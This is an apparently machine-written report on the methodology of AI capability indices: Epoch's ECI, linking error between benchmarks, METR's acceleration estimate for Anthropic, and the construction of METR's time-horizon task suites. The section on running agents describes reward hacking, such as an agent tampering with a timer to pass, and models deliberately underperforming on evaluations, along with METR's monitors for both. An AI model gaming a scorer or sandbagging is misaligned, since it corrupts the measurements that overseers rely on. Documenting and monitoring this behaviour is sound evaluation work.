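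The test case covered four periods, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. The resulting question difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data. Old estimates can still improve under this method because it averages in new evidence about a question.

Duolingo avoids a full refit because of the computation it requires, but that is not much of a problem for an AI index, since Ho and colleagues' original fit to 1,324 scores took several seconds at most. The main reason to freeze the ECI would be to keep its published history stable, and Epoch AI could get most of that benefit by archiving each release. Joint refitting therefore seems the better default for now. A maintainer could still run fixed-parameter calibration as a check, as the cancer researchers did, since a link is more trustworthy if both methods give the same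 result.

### The ECI's current procedure

Epoch AI normalises every score to run from 0 to 1, then includes a model only if it has four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Ho and colleagues had accepted four scores of any value. A model that qualifies keeps all its results, including those near 0 or 1, but Epoch AI raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers any score above 0.999 to 0.999.

The program then estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes together by a Bayesian method. This method combines a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before looking at the data, with the data to get a posterior, an updated range of plausible values. Abilities and difficulties have flat priors, so all values within a wide range start out equally plausible. The program makes no assumptions about release dates, developers or computing power.

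The program places priors on slopes and noise levels, and estimates the spread of those priors from all the benchmarks. If only a few common models have scores on a newly linked benchmark, the program therefore pulls its slope towards a typical value instead of fitting a line to two or three noisy points alone.

For each score, the statistical model uses a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to the range between 0 and 1. With p and s again standing for the expected score and the benchmark's noise,

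score ~ Beta(p × k, (1 − p) × k), where k = (1 − 4s²) / (4s²)

At the typical noise level of 0.1, k is 24, so the scores scatter about as much as they would on a test of 25 unrelated questions. Most benchmarks have many more questions than that, so the noise must come mostly from other sources, such as models that are unusually good at one subject and developers who run the same test differently.

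To fix the scale's zero and unit, Epoch AI adds two constraints. The difficulties must sum to zero, and the slopes must multiply to one. This gives every ability a raw value, which the program converts to the published scale:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (raw ability − raw Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (raw GPT-5 − raw Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

For example, an earlier fit by Ho and colleagues gave raw values of 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 was a quarter as far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 was above it, so the conversion would give it an ECI of 125.

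Adding a very hard benchmark changes the average difficulty and so shifts all the raw values, but the conversion cancels this shift. Changes in the raw values of the two anchor models can still move the newest models' scores. If a refit widened the raw gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5% and left every other model the same raw distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model at 174 would fall to about 172 with no change in its own results. The effect grows as the frontier moves further from 150, which may eventually justify a newer anchor. Epoch AI says it may revisit both anchors.

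The program can't compute the posterior exactly, so it draws thousands of samples from it. Each sample is a complete set of abilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels that is plausible given the scores. A short pilot run estimates how the unknowns vary together, and the main run uses this estimate to sample more efficiently. The main run has four independent chains of 1,000 draws each. If the chains differ too much or contain too little independent information, the program runs again with more draws. A model's published ECI is its average converted ability over all the draws, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

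### What the Bayesian method changed

Epoch AI adopted this procedure in November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Ho and colleagues had found the best-fitting values by least squares, with a mild penalty on large values. They drew their error bars by moving one model's ability until the fit became 5% worse. This is a reasonable sensitivity test, but the 5% is arbitrary and the resulting range has no stated probability.

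Each posterior draw contains an ability for every model, so Epoch AI can now count how often one model has a higher ability than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These comparisons account for errors that the two models share, but they assume that a single number describes a model's ability.

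The scores changed little. For models stronger than GPT-4, the average change was about one point, and Bogaart and colleagues found no notable change for any frontier model.

The new method has a weakness in how it handles perfect scores, as Tim H (2026) pointed out within days in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Least squares works in percentage points, so entering a perfect score as 99.9% or 99.99% makes almost no difference. The beta distribution uses the logarithm of the distance from 100%, which is quite different for those two values.

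For example, a model's only result might be a perfect score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and noise of 0.1. If that score is entered as 99.9%, the model's best-fitting ability is about 44 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If it is entered as 99.99%, the ability is about 49 points above. The four-score rule should reduce this effect considerably in the real index, and a maintainer who adds harder benchmarks promptly will have fewer perfect scores to handle.

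### Publishing the revised values

After a joint refit, the maintainer has to republish the whole series, because the scores of older models may have changed too. GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166 in Lee's article about its release, but 169 when Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on 9 November with 174. Epoch AI changed its statistical method at about the same time, though additional benchmark results may account for more of the difference.

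Revisions of this size are easy to mistake for progress. Comparing the 166 in Lee's article with Claude Fable 5.2's 174 gives a gain of eight points, but the gain between the values published together is five. Maintainers should therefore date every release and keep the old ones available, and anyone fitting a trend should take all the scores from the same release.

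## Estimating the error that linking adds

In the worked example, linking through three common models placed the new model at about 179. Suppose the strongest of the three, at 170, had scored 75% on the new benchmark instead of 62.2%. Its log-odds would be 1.1 instead of 0.5, and the three points would no longer lie on a straight line. If the maintainer holds the three abilities fixed and fits a line by least squares, the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.13 and the difficulty falls from 165 to about 162.3. The new model's unchanged score of 80% now places it at 173.

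The new model has lost six points, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year, because of a different model's score. Such a surprising score wouldn't be rare. At the ECI's typical noise level, scores around 62% have a standard deviation of nearly ten percentage points, so almost one in five will differ from the expected score by 13 percentage points or more.

The damage depends on where a model sits on the scale:

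| True ability | Ability from the altered link | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | +1 |
| 165 | 162 | −3 |
| 179 | 173 | −6 |
| 195 | 185 | −10 |

The altered line still passes fairly close to the common models, so scores within their range hardly change. Above that range, the wrong slope stretches or shrinks the gaps between scores, and the error grows the further a model is from the range. Maintainers add hard benchmarks to measure models above the old range, which is where this error grows.

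### Too few common models

If the common models' listed abilities are right and their scores are merely noisy, the usual formula for a fitted line gives the size of the error:

linking error ≈ (noise / slope) × √(1/n + distance² / (n × spread²))

Here n is the number of common models, spread is the standard deviation of their abilities, and distance is how far the new model's ability is from their average. The noise is in log-odds and is typically about 0.45 for scores in the middle of the curve.

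For the three models at 150, 160 and 170, the formula gives a linking error of about 6.6 points for a model at 179. Noise in the new model's own score adds about 5 points. Linking is therefore the larger source of error, and running the new model again would not reduce the linking error.

Spreading the common models out in ability also reduces the error. By the formula, using twelve common models instead of three, with the same spread, would halve the error to 3.3 points. Adding a single model at 180 to the original three would reduce it almost as much, to 3.6. Twelve frontier models from one season, all within a few points of 168, would leave it at about 7.

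A maintainer usually can't do that on the day, because the new model is the strongest one available. When stronger models arrive, a joint refit uses them to improve the link, so the newest scores in a stitched index are likely to move more than the old ones.

In practice, a new model has scores on several new benchmarks. If four of them had independent linking errors of 6.6 points each, the error in their average would be only 3.3 points. But when the same common models link all four, errors in those models' estimated abilities don't average out this way.

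A benchmark with few scores can also look much more precise than it is. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks, one of which had only five scores. When each benchmark had its own noise level, the fit could pass almost exactly through a handful of scores, making the benchmark's estimated noise almost zero. Zhu solved this by giving all the benchmarks the same noise level. Epoch AI's priors on noise levels protect against the same problem.

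### Common models that misstate their ability

Some errors don't shrink with more data. A developer may have trained a model on questions like those in the new benchmark, or tuned it for that style of test. The model's score is then too high for its ability, and a maintainer who uses it as a common model builds that error into the scale.

The direction of the error depends on which model has the advantage. When the strongest common model scores too high, as in the altered example, the benchmark looks easier and steeper than it is, and later models are rated too low. If the weakest model had the advantage instead, scoring 30% rather than 18.2%, the slope would fall to 0.067 and the new model would be rated at about 185, 12 points higher than in the altered example, which also has one inflated score.

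Suppose instead that all three common models had the same advantage, worth 0.5 in log-odds. The slope would stay at 0.1 and the benchmark would look five points easier. A new model without the advantage would be placed five points too low, while one that shared it would be placed correctly. Tuning therefore distorts a stitched index mainly when some models are tuned more than others.

One quick check is to leave out each common model in turn and refit the line. In the altered example, this puts the new model at 172 without the weakest model, 172 without the middle one and 179 without the strongest. The jackknife, a standard calculation, turns these three estimates into a standard error of about 4.6 points. The estimates also show that one model is responsible for most of the disagreement. They can't show whether that model is contaminated or the other two were unlucky, and three common models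 provide little other evidence.

The source of the scores also matters. Zhu relied on ten benchmarks to connect older and newer models, and developers supplied 40% of the scores on those ten, compared with 19% on the rest. The scores with the most obvious potential for bias were therefore concentrated in the data that linked the models. If rerunning everything would cost too much, an index maintainer can at least rerun the common models on the linking benchmarks.

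### Chains of links

A series that lasts a decade needs several generations of benchmarks. After the first link puts a new benchmark on the scale, results on that benchmark are used to place new models, and those models' results are used to place the next benchmark. If each link has an independent error of size s, the errors partly cancel, and the total after k links is about s × √k. With an error of 2 points per link, the total is about 4 points after four links and 6 after nine.

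The square root applies only if the errors are independent. If they are all in the same direction, they add up to 8 points after four links and 18 after nine. This could easily happen, for example if the strongest common model at every link is also the newest, and the newest models have had the most training on similar material. Each link would then repeat the mistake in the altered example, and the series would increasingly understate later models.

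Slope errors compound with each link. If every link stretches distances by 5%, a true gap of 10 points between two models looks like 12.2 points after four links. The models are still in the right order, and the older models' scores may still be right, but progress seems to be speeding up.

The ECI's benchmarks overlap, so the joint fit can compare the same two models through many combinations of benchmarks rather than a single chain. A shallow benchmark can also cover several generations of models. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 24 points above GPT-5's. Covering that gap takes about two benchmarks as steep as ARC-AGI, but one as shallow as WeirdML could cover it alone if its difficulty were at the right point on the scale. A maintainer who wants to avoid long chains should therefore keep a few shallow benchmarks, even though they are less precise.

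### The term PISA adds to trends

School testing programs have dealt publicly with this problem for years. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, compares students who took different versions of the test in different years. It links different groups of students through common questions, while the ECI links different benchmarks through common models.

The OECD requires enough common questions between rounds, and those questions must keep their measurement properties. PISA also changed its method in 2015, moving mostly to computers and changing how it scaled answers. Instead of recalculating all its past results, it counts the extra uncertainty when it tests whether a country's score has changed. For a difference between two rounds, the calculation is

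error of the change = √(first round's error² + second round's error² + linking error²)

The first two errors come from testing only a sample of students. For illustration, suppose each is 3 points and the linking error is also 3. The error of the change is then 5.2 points, compared with 4.2 without the linking error. A country's 9-point improvement would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the OECD ignored the linking error. Testing more students in that country would shrink the first two errors but not the linking error.

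In *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022) describe linking error as a measure of how much a trend would vary with a different choice of questions. In the simplest case, a statistician estimates how far each common question's difficulty seems to have shifted relative to the others, takes the standard deviation of those shifts, and divides it by the square root of the number of questions. PISA changed how it estimates the error in 2015. Robitzsch and Lüdtke conclude that the new version reflects different kinds of uncertainty, including errors in the statistical model itself, rather than generalising the old one. Even in a long-established procedure, the linking error therefore depends on what the statistician allows to vary.

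School tests also have more material to link with. *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, a paper on an international reading test, notes that each round of the test shares 60% of its questions with the next, as does each round of TIMSS, its counterpart in maths and science. The 2007 and 2011 rounds of TIMSS shared 126 eighth-grade maths questions. If shifts are independent, linking through 126 questions makes the error 11 times smaller than linking through one, whereas a dozen common models would make it 3.5 times smaller.

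PISA also plans its overlap. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes a design that spreads clusters of questions evenly across the versions of the test, except in subjects where the test adapts to the student. But an AI index must take much of its overlap from whichever benchmarks developers and leaderboards chose to run.

PISA's separate term for linking error would suit an index that links several benchmarks, especially one that holds old values fixed. The term would apply when comparing models from different generations, but would mostly be unnecessary for models that took the same tests. An error in a benchmark's difficulty shifts all the models measured by it equally, so it doesn't change the gaps between them. An error in the benchmark's slope would still distort those gaps, but it would distort a 2-point gap much less than a 40-point one.

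### What the ECI's intervals cover

Epoch AI doesn't publish a separate term for linking error, but if its statistical model is right, its published intervals already include the part that comes from having too few common models. When a new benchmark has only a few common models, its estimated difficulty varies a lot from one posterior draw to the next, and the estimated abilities of the models that depend on it vary with it.

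The intervals include little of the error from common models whose scores misstate their ability, because the statistical model treats the noise in each score as independent. Suppose a model tuned for agentic coding scores unusually well on five coding benchmarks. The program treats those scores as five separate pieces of evidence that the model is strong, so the interval can become narrower while the estimate gets worse. The intervals also leave out the choice of benchmarks, the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and the possibility that ability doesn't fit on one dimension.

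The intervals are also easy to misread around the two anchor models. In Epoch AI's data on record-setting models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 with no interval because it anchors the scale, not because its ability is known perfectly. An OpenAI model released a month earlier, in May 2024, scores 128.8, with an interval from 124.2 to 130.7.

Any error in the distance between the two anchors rescales every other gap in the index, and so changes the estimate of 14 points a year. It would not affect a claim that the pace has doubled, because it would change the rates in both periods by the same factor. A false acceleration would require an error that stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

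Zhu used one benchmark rather than two models to set the scale's zero and unit. The benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The median standard error on that scale falls from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth, mainly because people run more benchmarks on the best models. ECI intervals, by contrast, have widened as models moved away from GPT-5. Saturation can't widen the error bars on Zhu's scale, because Zhu's statistical model assumes that a score is equally informative everywhere on the log-odds scale. This difference is a reason not to read too much into where either scale's intervals are narrowest.

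### The same order with different spacing

In the altered example, the new model ranks first whether it is at 179 or 173, but its lead over the model at 170 shrinks from nine points to three. Anyone who checked the link by comparing only rankings would miss this change.

Zhu found the same problem in real data while trying to measure how fast AI has become cheaper. List prices alone are not enough to measure this, because a new model may cost as much as the old one but be much better. Zhu therefore estimated how price varies with capability and used that relationship to calculate how prices changed from January 2025 to July 2026 at constant capability.

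Zhu built the scale by fixed-parameter calibration, starting from the ten linking benchmarks. This stops a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale, but any defect in those ten affects the whole scale.

To look for such defects, Zhu tested whether models of equal estimated ability but different release years scored differently on the same benchmark. They did on six of the nine benchmarks the test could cover. Contamination could explain this, since later models have had more opportunity to train on published questions, but models from different years also differ in other ways. A more direct test would compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, but this was impossible for seven of the ten benchmarks because they were older than nearly all the models.

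Zhu then refitted the scale without the six flagged benchmarks. Across 496 models, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998. The price results changed much more, by an amount that depended on how Zhu handled uncertainty in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of uncertainty | Yearly price fall, all ten | Without the flagged six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
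| Correct for it by regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Draw plausible abilities from the fit | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

These rates are in natural logarithms. In the first row, a fall of 0.89 means prices dropped by 59% a year, and a fall of 0.38 means 32%. The last row uses the method Zhu chose in advance. Its interval includes zero, so the effect isn't established under that method. Zhu notes that this method tends to weaken the relationship between price and capability, and says the right method can't be determined from the data.

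Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the models' average capability gain, which in the first row was 1.48 standard deviations before and 1.55 after. But the estimated price of an extra standard deviation of capability roughly halved, because the models had moved relative to one another. A correlation between rankings can't detect this kind of movement.

The result shows that a near-perfect rank correlation is very weak evidence that a trend is sound. Maintainers who want to reassure people about a link should report how much the distances between models change, for example the gap between models released a year apart. The smaller scale isn't necessarily the correct one, because removing six of the ten linking benchmarks also removes most of the data connecting the two eras, so its linking error may be larger.

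### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

Judging whether AI progress has accelerated means comparing the distance covered in one period with the distance covered in another, so the answer depends entirely on the scale's spacing. The most prominent recent answer comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic used AECI to assess Claude Mythos Preview, says that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A companion entry on Epoch AI adds that most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data. Few of the internal and public scores overlap, so AECI and ECI values aren't directly comparable.

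Outside developers' models presumably have few scores on Anthropic's private tests, so most of the links would come from Anthropic's own models. That makes AECI a poor tool for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, but it is less of a problem for Anthropic's own trend. To look for acceleration, the company fits two straight lines to its scores over time, one before a break and one after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, but an error that stretches only the recent part of the scale would change it.

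METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

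Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest is well below the 95% interval and would mean hardly any acceleration. Drawing also on interviews and other internal data, METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

A rough calculation shows how linking error could exaggerate an acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the break. If the newest benchmarks' slopes were 20% too low, recent distances would be 25% too large. The true recent rate would then be about 23 points a year, and the acceleration would be 1.5 times, not 1.9. There is no particular reason to think AECI has this error, but an outsider can't rule it out. Anthropic's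 benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, as METR acknowledges, which makes the error harder to check for.

The public ECI is a partial check because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of about 1.7. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) also reports the break in the public index. A bad internal link is therefore unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, though the two indices share data and some errors could affect both.

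When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second explanation is right, the error in measured ability differs among the common models, and a joint fit cannot reveal this from the scores alone.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models on METR's chart rule that out, and reports that recent additions raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A linking error could also produce a jump if one model were the first to depend mainly on newly added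 benchmarks. The chart has too few points after the break to distinguish these possibilities well.

METR guesses that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and suggests that Anthropic may have got the same boost later. If so, the period before October 2025 was an unusually slow baseline, and the ratio would be less useful for predicting what comes next.

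Headlines mostly leave out these distinctions. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The number is also relevant to safety decisions. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading the assessment that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

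The evidence favours a real acceleration, but it is much weaker on whether the factor is 1.4 or 2. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Anthropic could still publish how the ratio changes when it leaves out each common model and each group of benchmarks in turn. That would reveal very little about how it trains its models, and would show whether the estimate depends heavily on a few models or benchmarks.

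## Writing and timing longer tasks

In a task suite, the time people need for a new task sets its place on the scale, so contaminated or unlucky model results can't shift it. But the tasks are hard to produce, because each has to be a single long piece of work that a program can score, and somebody has to find out how long skilled people need for it.

### Deciding what to sample

The maintainer starts by defining the kind of work the suite represents. METR's tasks are mostly software-related and come from RE-Bench, HCAST, and a set of shorter tasks. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differ in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A two-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do in another field, such as bookkeeping.

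METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks, though it described its principles in several places, including the original paper and its criteria for tasks submitted by outsiders. After the first update, METR acknowledged that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and blamed the lack of rigid selection criteria. A maintainer starting today should write the rule before choosing tasks, because it is hard to tell afterwards whether a change in the trend came from the agents or the tasks.

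The rule should also cover the mix of tasks at each length. Tasks differ in topic and messiness, and METR notes that the types most common at a given length have a lot of influence on the results. If most of the ten-hour tasks were in cybersecurity and most of the forty-hour tasks were in machine learning, an agent that was weak at machine learning would seem to hit a length limit somewhere between the two, even though the change in topic caused its failures.

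The tasks also need to extend well beyond the current best horizon. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would pass 77% of ten-hour tasks and 23% of 160-hour tasks, which are four weeks of full-time work. To measure that agent well, a suite should include plenty of tasks throughout that range.

### One long task, not many short ones

METR counts a set of a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even though one person would need a thousand hours to solve them all. It treats a search for a few details in ten million words of text the same way. Many people, or many copies of a model, could split either job and work in parallel.

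Including such a task would also distort the results. If the scorer required all thousand answers to be correct, an agent that solved each problem 99% of the time would pass only about once in 23,000 attempts. The task would look nearly impossible, even though it would only measure how often the agent fails one-hour problems. If the scorer required 900 correct answers instead, the same agent would pass practically every time, and this would count as success on a thousand-hour task.

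METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Adding people would not help much because the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

Many real projects can be only partly split among people. For example, a project might have four separate parts that take eight hours each, followed by eight hours of joining them. One person would need 40 hours, but four people could finish in 16. METR excludes work that people can "trivially" split, which leaves the task writer to judge a case like this. Such cases should become more common as tasks get longer, since a project of several weeks usually has some separable parts. A maintainer could record both times for each task and check whether the trend changes much depending on which is used.

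### Building the scorer

A scorer is a program that decides whether an attempt passes. METR launches about a thousand runs for each model it evaluates, so grading them all by hand would be slow, and graders might disagree. But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Kwa and colleagues as saying that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgments. Their tasks also didn't require coordinating or competing with other agents.

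The drawback gets worse as tasks get longer. A two-hour task might be to repair one function, and a handful of tests can check the result. Someone who builds a product over a month makes hundreds of choices about what it should do, and would normally ask the client about many of them. A self-contained task has no client to ask, so the writer has to settle those questions in the instructions or build a scorer that accepts every reasonable answer. Longer instructions can contain more gaps and contradictions. By writing them, the writer also does part of the task in advance, because working out what to build is often a large share of a long project.

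METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its first suite. In follow-up work, agents' results dropped substantially when METR scored the work holistically rather than by algorithm. A suite could therefore have accurate human times for every task and still overstate how well agents handle ordinary projects of the same length.

### Timing people

METR contracts professionals to attempt the tasks. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, which discusses the paper by Kwa and colleagues, adds that participants earned extra for speed or success. Participants failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour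 limit. The agents in that study had a generous cap on how much text they could process, but no time limit.

METR sets a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in 90 minutes, three hours and six hours, METR multiplies the three times and takes the cube root, which gives three hours. The ordinary average would be three and a half hours. The geometric mean suits a scale measured in doublings, because the fastest time is one doubling below three hours and the slowest is one doubling above.

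If a fourth person gave up after seven hours, the estimate would still be three hours, even though the task now looks harder. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that the method ignores failed attempts and the uncertainty of an average based on only a few successes.

METR's times come from contractors who have never seen the project before. Someone who works on it every day might finish much faster, so METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. This is the fairer comparison with an agent, which also starts without context, but the times are probably longer than the same work would take inside a company.

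### Running the agents and checking for cheating

METR first tries each agent on a small development set, where it picks a suitable scaffold (or harness) and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then tests the agent on a separate, larger test set, so the adjustments don't favour the tasks used for scoring.

The choice of scaffold may not matter much for recent models. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR compared the commercial tools Codex and Claude Code with its own scaffolds and found no significant difference. The choice mattered more for older models. When METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to the open-source Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria.

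The agent now gets six independent attempts at each task, down from about eight in the original study. Afterwards METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget, which is the amount of text it can read and write before the run is cut off. This check should matter more as tasks get longer, because an agent that runs out of budget halfway through a long project looks like one that could not complete it.

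METR also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task. For example, an agent asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. TH1.1 had only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so wrongly passing an agent on one of them because of a missed hack would raise its success rate in that range by 20 percentage points.

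An agent may instead fail long tasks on purpose, which would make its measured horizon too short. Better human timings would not correct this error. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, and that METR has improved its automated monitors for both cheating and deliberate underperformance.

Once the scores are final, METR fits a curve for each agent and uses it to estimate the agent's horizon. If the suite has changed, older agents need to attempt the new tasks too, or the trend will mix results from different tests. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for TH1.1. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major scaffold changes, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR had already run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks, using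 the old software, before OpenAI retired them. Access to old models is therefore useful for writing longer tasks as well as for linking benchmarks, and a maintainer should run models close to retirement on new tasks as soon as the tasks are ready.

### What METR changed between TH1 and TH1.1

The first update shows how much of a suite can change in less than a year:

| | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
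|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Of those, estimated | 8 | 26 |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The other 102 carried over unchanged and make up fewer than half of the new suite. Of the updated tasks, 27 got only a new definition, 13 got only a new human time, and 13 got both, so METR revised the human time for about one in six of the tasks it kept. Human time is a more stable basis for a scale than scores that change with every refit, but it can still be revised.

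All 73 tasks added in TH1.1 came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original suite and added them after they passed its quality checks. Building TH1.1 therefore partly meant clearing a backlog. This is quicker than designing long tasks from scratch, but a maintainer can only do it until the backlog runs out.

The suite most needed more long tasks, and TH1.1 has 17 more tasks of eight hours or more than TH1. But the number of these with measured human times fell by one, so the share that people had timed dropped from 43% to 16%. Cotra cited the low share of timed tasks and the small number of very long tasks as reasons not to take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

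Changing the task suite also changed METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving, though most of the new time horizons stayed within the old error bars.

### Why so few long tasks have timings

An eight-hour limit makes it hard to time tasks that take much longer than that. Suppose a task typically takes people 16 hours, and their times vary by about a factor of two either way (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Only about one person in six would finish within the limit. Their geometric mean time would be about five and a half hours, roughly a third of the typical time. An expert's guess of 16 hours would be much more accurate than that measurement.

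Removing the limit helps only if people stay to the end, and someone stuck in the third week of a project has much more reason to quit than someone stuck on a two-hour task. If half the people who start a 40-hour task succeed, collecting three successful completion times takes about six attempts. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* says that the timings for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years and are still incomplete, and expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially.

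It may also become harder to find people who will do the work without AI. METR had this problem in a separate study of how much AI speeds up software developers, which required them to do some tasks unaided. According to its progress report, some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to make that work faster. A maintainer who wants several weeks of unaided work from a skilled programmer could face the same reluctance. Letting people use AI would solve the recruitment problem, but human times would then fall as AI improved, and tasks from different years would no longer be comparable.

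Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses either an expert's estimate or the time a tester took during quality checks. Both are reasonable substitutes, but a tester may already know the task, and an expert may not foresee where a newcomer would get stuck. If these errors are in the same direction for many tasks, adding more estimated tasks would not average them out.

A long task with only an estimated time is still better than no long task, because an agent's success or failure on a task of very roughly 40 hours gives evidence about its ability that results on two-hour tasks can't. A maintainer can also time a sample of the long tasks and compare the results with the experts' estimates to see whether the estimates are too high or too low on average. That seems a better use of a limited budget than timing only the easiest long tasks, because experts probably estimate those best anyway.

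### TH2 and a horizon of about a week

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues write in the full title of their paper that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure".

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. In TH1 and TH1.1, METR had timed people on most tasks, and the tasks without timings were mostly the longest ones. The horizons of the strongest agents now depend largely on people's estimates of how long the tasks would take.

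Faisal, citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, and it would multiply the horizon by ten every year.

A trend fitted to many models is much more informative about the new pace than a comparison of two headline numbers. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon in late October was 40 hours, the frontier took about five months to double, not 3.6. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and the two figures come from different suites.

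If the horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, a suite will need longer tasks to keep up. An agent with a 40-hour horizon today would be followed in a year by one with a 400-hour horizon. A person working full time needs ten weeks to complete a 400-hour task, and the frontier would rise by more than half in that time. For tasks longer than about 600 hours, the horizon would double before a person timing the task could finish it. At the current pace, the frontier would reach 600 hours in early 2028.

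Timing can therefore fall behind even with unlimited money, unless the maintainer starts well before any agent can do the tasks. It would make sense to begin the 400-hour timings now, while the best agents still struggle with 40-hour tasks. The maintainer would risk spending months on tasks that are broken or badly matched to what later agents find difficult, but waiting for the suite to saturate would leave too little time to measure anything.

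### Work that a program can't score

METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both skills are relevant to automating AI research, which involves judging which experiments are worth running and whether an argument for a new direction is good.

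Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful. But it also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to what METR calls "borderline above the bar".

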